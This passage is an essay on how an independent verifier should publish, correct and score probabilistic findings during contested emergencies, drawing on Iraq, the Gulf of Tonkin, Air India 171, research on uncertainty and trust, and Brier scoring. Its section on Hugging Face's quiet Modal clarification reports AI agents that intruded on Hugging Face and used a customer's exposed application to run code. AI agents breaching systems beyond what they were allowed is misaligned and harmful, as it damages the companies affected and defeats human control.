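Some people were still undecided after the leaders had made up their minds. Congress voted on Vietnam without seeing Herrick's cable. Senator J. William Fulbright, who had steered the resolution through the Senate, said in 1968 that he would not have rushed into action if he had known about the cable. He was speaking in hindsight and had come to oppose the war, but his claim is plausible. Legislators and voters who read the public papers on Iraq could also still have changed their minds. A verifier should therefore write mainly for the undecided people who share the decision,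 and only secondarily to persuade the claimant.

### Testing the safeguards

Publishing a finding to everyone at once would have made the biggest difference in the Gulf of Tonkin. Johnson briefed congressional leaders that evening, hours after the cable arrived, and could have told them that the commander on the scene wanted an evaluation. A navy can't publish its signals during a battle, but a summary for the members of Congress about to vote would have revealed no valuable secrets. The DIA's assessment did reach the public, but through a leak with no official text, so readers couldn't check what the analysts had estimated or why their confidence was low.

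ElBaradei's report shows the limit of this safeguard. Everyone heard it at the same time, but it did not delay the war. Publication did leave a useful record for later judging both the inspectors and Cheney, though that did not help anyone hurt in the meantime.

Giving leaders and the public the same text would have prevented most of the changes in the American paper on Iraq. A shared text can't contain secret sources, but most of the caveats, such as "we judge", were not secret. If part of a finding must stay classified, analysts can write the public judgements first and put the secret evidence in a classified annex, so that nobody has to rewrite the likelihoods for a second audience.

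Decision-makers may not read past the summary, which is another reason to put the doubts in the opening sentences. Members of Congress could read the full classified estimate before they voted on Iraq, but no more than six senators read beyond its summary, according to congressional aides who spoke to the Washington Post.

A right to correct misquotation works best when it is used before a speech. The State Department's analysts got most of the dubious claims out of Powell's draft. Grossi's clearest corrections came after the bombing had started, even though Netanyahu's office had overstated the report almost two weeks before the attack, which left time for a direct reply.

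Checking speeches in advance is risky, however. A minister could tell the legislature that the verifier had "cleared" the text, and the verifier would then have lent its name to the government's argument, as the JIC did. The verifier should correct quotations of its own findings and refuse to approve anything else. It should also publish its corrections. Powell's reviewers could object only in private, so he could accept the corrections he liked and ignore the others without being publicly contradicted.

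Naming the dissenting agencies would have helped readers of the public paper on Iraq. "Some believe" suggests a few scattered doubters, whereas "the Department of Energy, which has the government's nuclear experts, disagrees" would have led readers to ask why the experts disagreed. The Senate committee found that in each dispute the dissenting agency was widely regarded as the leading expert. Britain has since adopted a version of this safeguard. According to the UK Government, when the Joint Intelligence Committee can't agree, its chairman records the dissent in a note on the face of the assessment.

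The Venezuela memorandum named its dissenters, but the officials who oversaw it still lost their posts. Naming a dissenting agency can also help someone who overstates the finding, because they can quote the one agency that partly agrees with them. The remedy is to state exactly how far the dissent goes. The FBI's analysts disagreed about whether some officials had helped with migration, which is a much weaker claim than that the government directed a gang. In the verifier's case, giving the dissenter's field of expertise is usually enough, because an angry minister would mostly use a name to assign blame.

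Protection from dismissal would not have changed the decisions of 2025. The government had flown more than 130 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador under the Act before the memorandum existed, and the bombs had already fallen when the DIA assessed the damage. Dismissals affect later findings. An analyst who has seen two senior colleagues removed may choose "moderate" where the evidence supports "high", or leave a judgement out. This is hard to measure because a report doesn't show what was left out.

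ElBaradei was better protected because he answered to a board of many countries. The United States opposed his reappointment in 2005 but could not dismiss him, and it eventually gave up. Butler recommended a different kind of protection, which was to make the JIC's chairman someone "demonstrably beyond influence, and thus probably in his last post". Someone with no further career to protect is harder to threaten, though a minister can still end that last post early.

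Probably no single safeguard on this list would have stopped the invasion of Iraq. Together they might have made the vote in Congress closer, because the public would have seen who doubted the evidence on the tubes, and why. But they would not have corrected the agencies' "high confidence" in weapons that did not exist, because safeguards that preserve a finding's wording also preserve its mistakes.

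### Preparing for misuse in the invented case

The verifier can't stop the interior minister from misquoting it, but it can reply before the vote. At hour 42 it sends every legislator this correction:

> The interior minister said today that we had examined logs in which the AI system orders the shutdown. We have not established that the system ordered it. We estimate about a 12% chance that an AI system acting alone stopped card payments. The government supplied the logs, and the telecoms operator's records show no traffic from that system.

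The verifier's correction repeats the published wording and figure exactly, so nobody can claim the verifier has changed its position. It doesn't speculate about the minister's motives. If an opposition leader says the verifier has caught the government staging the outage, the verifier should correct that just as quickly, since it put the chance of staging at 26% with low confidence. If it corrects only one side, it will soon look partisan.

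Some protection has to be in place before the emergency. The law could require any motion for emergency powers to include the verifier's headline and opening paragraph in full. It could also require the government to say whether it accepts the verifier's stated likelihood and, if not, what probability it would give and on what evidence. Ministers could still disagree, but they would have to do so openly, as Cheney did, and legislators could ask whether ministers had addressed the evidence or only the verifier's reputation.

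The head of the verifier should serve a single fixed term, and a body other than the claimant should decide on any removal. Complete immunity from removal would be a mistake, because it would also protect an incompetent or corrupt head. A large majority of the legislature could be allowed to remove the head for misconduct, but not during an emergency.

None of that would be secure if the government won the vote. The powers it wants would let ministers make law by decree, and one of their first decrees could abolish the verifier. Any grant of emergency powers should therefore bar ministers from changing the verifier's founding law, its budget or its right to publish.

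## Correcting findings and checking the verifier's record

Five days after the vote in the invented case, the hosting company hands over its own copy of the server logs, made before the government could have altered them. The copy matches the government's version. The verifier now has to change figures that legislators have read and both sides have quoted.

### Showing what changed and why

ODNI requires American intelligence analysts to state how a major judgement differs from the last one they published and what new information or reasoning led to the change. A verifier should therefore publish the old figure, the new figure and the evidence for the revision.

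| Explanation | First finding, hour 40 | Revised finding, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Attack directed by people | 43% | 57% |
| Staged by the government | 26% | 2% |
| Ordinary fault | 19% | 26% |
| AI system acting alone | 12% | 15% |

Below the table, it could write:

> We now put the chance that an AI system acting alone stopped card payments at about 15%, up from 12%. The hosting company's copy of the server logs matches the government's, so we have cut the chance of staging from 26% to 2%, which makes every other explanation more likely. We have no new evidence that an AI system acted alone. We advise keeping the accused system disconnected for another seven days.

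Without the third sentence, the government's supporters could present the rise from 12% to 15% as new support for its claim. The figure rose only because a rival explanation became very unlikely.

The verifier said in its first statement that a match would cause this fall from 26% to 2%, so the new figure doesn't correct an error. If the verifier had instead found a mistake in its arithmetic, or revised its estimate of how often governments stage outages, it should say so plainly, because a mistake, unlike a new record, gives readers a reason to doubt the other figures too.

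ODNI lets analysts who write recurring reports, such as daily crisis updates, do so without confirming that their judgements are unchanged. A verifier shouldn't use that exemption, because legislators who hear nothing can't tell whether the evidence is the same or nobody has looked at it.

ODNI's standards also don't require earlier versions to stay available, but a public verifier needs such a requirement. The verifier should number and date each version, leave the old ones online with a link to the newest, and list all the changes in one place. A legislator who quoted 26% in the debate can then show that the figure was correct at the time, and the verifier can't make its record look better by editing old versions.

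### The Modal clarification

Hugging Face was less open about a small correction in July 2026. It had just published a technical timeline of the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, and Reuters had reported that the agents also reached Modal, a cloud platform. Early on 29 July, Nolan wrote in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (2026) that the agents had "breached a second technology company". Later that day, Forlini reported that Hugging Face had "quietly updated" its post to say that Modal's infrastructure "was not compromised in any way".

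The new text seems to have been right. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, a customer's online application let anyone on the internet run code without logging in, and the agent used it. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, had told Reuters much the same on 28 July, in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted.

But without a notice of the change, outsiders can't tell what Hugging Face had written before. Nolan reported that neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had named Modal in its recent account. According to Modal's undated note, the timeline names Modal. Both could be correct if Hugging Face added the name when it edited the post. Readers also can't tell whether Hugging Face checked the point itself or accepted Modal's word. Its new wording closely resembles Modal's, so the two statements may come from a single source.

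Hugging Face's first notice, on 16 July, linked to GitHub, a site that stores successive versions of files. If the timeline also linked there, a programmer could perhaps recover the earlier text, but few other readers would know to try.

Hugging Face cleared up a misleading impression within about two days, while still dealing with the intrusion. A dated line at the top of the post would have been enough to mark the change. OpenAI did this better the same week by dating the updates to its own page. An unannounced edit would hurt a verifier more, because a minister could claim that the verifier had changed its story under pressure, and it would struggle to prove otherwise.

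### One line in the Air India report

A correction may not undo the effect of an ambiguous sentence in a first report. On 12 June 2025, Air India flight 171 crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its preliminary findings a month later, as international rules require.

According to AAIB's *Preliminary Report* (2025), the two switches that control fuel to the engines "transitioned" from RUN to CUTOFF about a second apart. The investigators paraphrased part of the cockpit recording, in which one pilot asked the other "why did he cutoff" and the other replied that he had not. The investigators did not identify the speakers, quote their exact words or comment on what the exchange showed.

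People drew very different conclusions:

| Who | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Stewarts (2025), a law firm leading claims over the crash | Neither pilot cut off the fuel on purpose |
| An aviation library's entry for *Preliminary Report, B788 (VT-ANB), vicinity Ahmedabad, India, 2025* | The recording confirms that one of the pilots caused the cut-off |
| A judge of India's Supreme Court, quoted by NDTV | The report contains no insinuation against the pilot |

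BBC's *Fuel to engines cut off before Air India crash, preliminary report says* turned the paraphrase into a direct quotation, "why did you cut off?", making it look as though the investigators had published the pilot's words. Five days after the report came out, Reuters quoted a source who said that, in American officials' early assessment, the recording supported the view that the captain had cut off the fuel. The head of the US National Transportation Safety Board called such coverage premature and speculative, according to GDN Online's *NTSB chair says media reports on Air India crash are speculative, premature*.

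The exchange is weak evidence about the cause. A pilot who denies moving the switches may have moved them deliberately, moved them without noticing, or not touched them at all. The AAIB also mentioned a 2018 American bulletin about operators finding similar switches with their locks disengaged, and noted that Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections. But it found no report of a defect in this aircraft's fuel switches since 2023. Readers therefore had evidence for opposing theories but no indication of how likely each was.

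The AAIB warned in its foreword that the information could change and that using the report to assign blame "could lead to erroneous interpretations", but that warning is on page 2 and the exchange is on page 14. A sentence straight after the exchange would have been more useful: "This does not establish who or what moved the switches." It would have fit the factual style of a preliminary report, since a limit on what investigators know is also a fact.

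Leaving out the exchange would have been a poor solution, because it was important and somebody might have leaked it. Publishing the full transcript might have settled some arguments, but the AAIB says the law absolutely prohibits it from disclosing cockpit recordings.

The Indian government tried to correct the impression afterwards. Its solicitor general told the Supreme Court that the aviation ministry had issued a press note because of "some misconception", according to Deccan Herald. In August 2025 the Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) stated that the report "does not contain any conclusion". The final report was still not public by 18 November 2026 (Mohanty, 2026, *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages': Centre tells SC*). For sixteen months, the fullest official account of what the pilots said about the switches had been two sentences of paraphrase. The captain's father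 was among those asking the court for an independent investigation.

### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Officials may worry that readers will stop trusting a body that admits doubt and then changes its figures. Researchers have tested how each of these affects trust.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text containing one number, such as the count of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw the number alone. Others also saw a range, or a sentence saying that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The average ratings were:

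| | Number alone | With a range | With a vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The vague sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary) and trust in the writers by 0.28. With the range, the differences were 0.17 and 0.02, and neither was statistically significant.

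In a second experiment, the vague sentence again lowered trust in the number but not in the writers. Doubling the width of the range did not clearly change how uncertain the number seemed to readers, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. A verifier that gives a range of 12–42% should therefore say that the range is wide. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a later study, also found that admitting uncertainty without quantifying it reduced trust in the information more than giving a range did.

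Newer work mostly supports this. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies had found no effect.

An average of zero could still come from opposite reactions that cancel out. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, started from the idea that people dislike hearing doubt about evidence that supports their views. Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such pattern, even on contested subjects such as immigration. If the idea is right, the government's supporters would most dislike hearing doubt about evidence of an AI attack, while its opponents would most dislike hearing doubt about evidence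 that the attack was staged.

A confidence rating may have a larger effect than a range. In three experiments with 6,489 people, *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* found that readers responded more strongly to signs of poor evidence than to signs of good evidence. A verifier that writes "low confidence" should expect some readers to trust the finding less, which is reasonable if the evidence is weak.

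Trust after a reversal is a separate matter. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues showed 800 people a fictitious health authority's statement that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. According to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), the statement came in four versions:

- no mention of uncertainty
- uncertainty with no explanation
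- uncertainty because few people had received the vaccine so far
- uncertainty because tracking patients' outcomes was messy

Everyone then read new evidence that the statement was wrong. People who had seen a warning of uncertainty lost less trust in the authority, and explaining the reason did not appear to do harm.

*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result for announcements about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. Trust in a government representative generally fell when later evidence was disappointing, but it fell further if the first announcement had sounded certain. The difference was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation.

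In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments on COVID-19 with more than 6,000 Americans. They found that emphasising uncertainty in projections reduced trust in some contexts. Playing it down increased support at first, but a later reversal could shrink that gain or leave trust lower than before. A verifier might therefore gain from sounding certain if it expects to publish only once, but probably not if it expects to revise its findings.

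Most of these experiments used brief online texts, often about invented events, and measured reactions immediately. None tested a verifier whose finding a minister was attacking on television. The experiments give good reason to think that a numerical range does little damage to trust, but weaker reason to think that warning people early that a finding may change would preserve trust in a verifier after a real reversal.

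### Testing whether revisions are predictable

The rule that possible future estimates must average out to the present one also lets a verifier check its estimates before anyone knows the truth. The first estimate for an AI system acting alone was 11.5% before rounding. Suppose the analysts thought there was a 30% chance that the next record would raise it to 25%. If *x* is the estimate they would reach otherwise:

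0.30 × 25 + 0.70 × *x* = 11.5

This gives *x* = 4 ÷ 0.70, or about 6%, so the estimate should fall from 11.5% if the record shows nothing. If it stayed at 11.5%, the average would be 0.30 × 25 + 0.70 × 11.5, or about 15.6%, and the verifier should already be publishing that figure. People often leave the estimate unchanged because they think about what a discovery would mean and forget that failing to make it is also evidence.

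If readers can predict from a series of revisions that the next estimate will be higher, the present one is too low. Suppose the verifier's weekly estimates of the probability of an AI attack were 12%, 16%, 21%, 27%, 33% and 40%. If each revision were equally likely to go up or down, five rises in a row would happen about 3% of the time. The analysts may be staying too close to their first estimate, or releasing bad news gradually to avoid embarrassment.

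However, a probability can fall steadily for legitimate reasons. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker is hiding in a network, and that each weekly search has a 30% chance of finding an attacker who is there. After one, two and three searches that find nothing, the probability falls to about 7%, 5% and 4%. Each search will probably lower the estimate slightly, but it could also find an attacker and raise the estimate to 100%, which has a 3% chance of happening in the first search. Averaged over both outcomes, the expected change is zero.

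A steady rise in the number of accounts known to be affected, as in the Hugging Face attack, is not a sign of bias, but a steady rise in estimates of the final total would be.

### The Brier score

Once the truth is known, the verifier can score its findings. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between each finding's stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false.

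Suppose the final investigation finds that a gang attacked the payment network and that the damage did not spread. Three of the verifier's findings, including an 80% chance that the damage was limited to that network, would score as follows:

| Finding | Stated probability | Result | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system acted alone | 12% | False | 0.12² = 0.014 |
| People directed an attack | 43% | True | 0.57² = 0.325 |
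| The damage was limited to the payment network | 80% | True | 0.20² = 0.040 |
| Average | | | 0.126 |

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. The officials in Jeffrey Friedman's study who read a warning about overconfidence scored 0.274, so they would have done better by answering 50% every time.

Analysts get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For an analyst who believes a claim is 43% likely, the expected score is 0.245 for reporting 43% and 0.298 for reporting 20%, where lower is better. But reporting 50% would give an expected score of 0.25, so an analyst whose belief is near 50% loses little by timidly reporting 50%.

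A score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. A verifier that was given only routine outages, and always put the chance of an AI attack at 1%, would score almost perfectly without investigating any of them. A fair comparison applies a simple rule to the same claims. If the starting probabilities for the three findings were 10%, 25% and 60%, using them unchanged would have scored 0.244. The verifier's 0.126 is much better, but three findings are far too few to prove any skill.

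In a 2014 study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts, Mandel and Barnes found that analysts were very good at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and that senior analysts did better than junior ones. The forecasts were too cautious, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more to policy, but adjusting them to be bolder reduced this problem substantially.

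This is encouraging evidence that professionals can produce a good record on serious subjects. But the Canadian analysts were forecasting events whose outcomes were soon known. A verifier mostly judges causes, which nobody may ever establish for certain, as with the origin of COVID-19. If it can score its judgments only in cases that are later solved, its record will probably look too good, because those are likely to be the easier cases.

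### Why twenty findings prove little

A verifier that has worked through only a few real emergencies can't show that it is well calibrated. Suppose it has given twenty separate claims an 80% chance of being true. If 80% is right, about 16 should turn out to be true, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 1.8. If such claims are true only 70% of the time, the expected number is 14, with a standard deviation of about 2. These ranges overlap, so twenty claims are too few to reliably distinguish the two rates.

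| | Truth is 80% | Truth is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number true out of 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Chance of 16 or more | 63% | 24% |
| Chance of exactly 16 | 22% | 13% |

Even a perfect-looking result of 16 is only about 1.7 times as probable for the well-calibrated verifier as for the overconfident one, which makes it weaker evidence than the telecoms operator's records in the invented case. The Brier score doesn't help much either, because claiming 80% when the truth is 70% worsens the expected score by only 0.01. With 200 findings, the expected numbers would be 160 and 140, each give or take about 6, and the two verifiers would be easy to tell apart. But collecting that many would take 200 years at one emergency a year with one main finding each.

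### Reviews, exercises and smaller claims

When results are scarce, reviewers can grade the quality of the work. American agencies have a rating scale for this, based on ODNI's nine standards for analytic tradecraft. Van Gelder, whose research group tested the scale, describes it in detail. Reviewers grade eight of the standards from poor to excellent. For the ninth, accuracy, they use the labels "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", with no numerical score. The group found that single reviewers often disagreed, but combining three reviewers' ratings gave reasonably consistent results. Some reviewers thought the scale encouraged box-ticking, for example by rewarding a report for mentioning assumptions whether or not they were the right ones.

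A review like this can happen within days, so it could find a missing source description or an explanation the verifier ignored before the verifier's next update. But it can't show whether claims the verifier rated 80% likely turn out to be true 80% of the time.

Exercises can test the verifier's accuracy because their organisers know the answer. An outside team could build a simulated outage, choose its cause, and give the verifier's analysts 36 hours of incomplete and partly false records. Ten exercises a year with ten scored claims in each would produce 200 results in two years.

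The claims within an exercise aren't independent, though, because an analyst who wrongly trusts one set of logs may get several answers wrong. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of claims by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of claims in each exercise and *r* is the correlation between their results. With ten claims per exercise and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 200 claims give about as much information as 54 independent ones, which is still far better than twenty. More exercises with fewer claims in each would be better still.

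Analysts in an exercise also know that somebody has designed a problem for them, so they may suspect an attack more readily than they should. The organisers can reduce this bias by making most of the outages ordinary faults, as most real ones are. They can't easily reproduce a minister's anger or the fear of making a mistake that affects the whole country. Good results would therefore show that the analysts can reason well under time pressure, but not how they would behave under political pressure.

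Scoring smaller claims in real cases partly fills that gap. In the invented case, the verifier gave about a two in three chance that the hosting company's logs would match, and learned the answer within a week. It could also estimate when payments would resume, whether a second network would fail, or whether a missing record would turn up. These claims test the analysts during a real emergency, and others can check the answers. But skill at predicting when a server will restart may not carry over to judging whether a government is lying, so the verifier should report the two kinds of score separately.

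The verifier could also improve its average score by adding easy claims, such as a 99% chance that payments have stopped. To prevent this, it should decide before an emergency which questions will be scored, starting with the seven that make up the government's claim. Someone outside the verifier should decide which claims proved true, because the people who wrote a provisional finding have a motive to interpret the final evidence in its favor. The verifier should publish every result, including unresolved claims and exercises that went badly, so that legislators can see its record before they have to rely on it.
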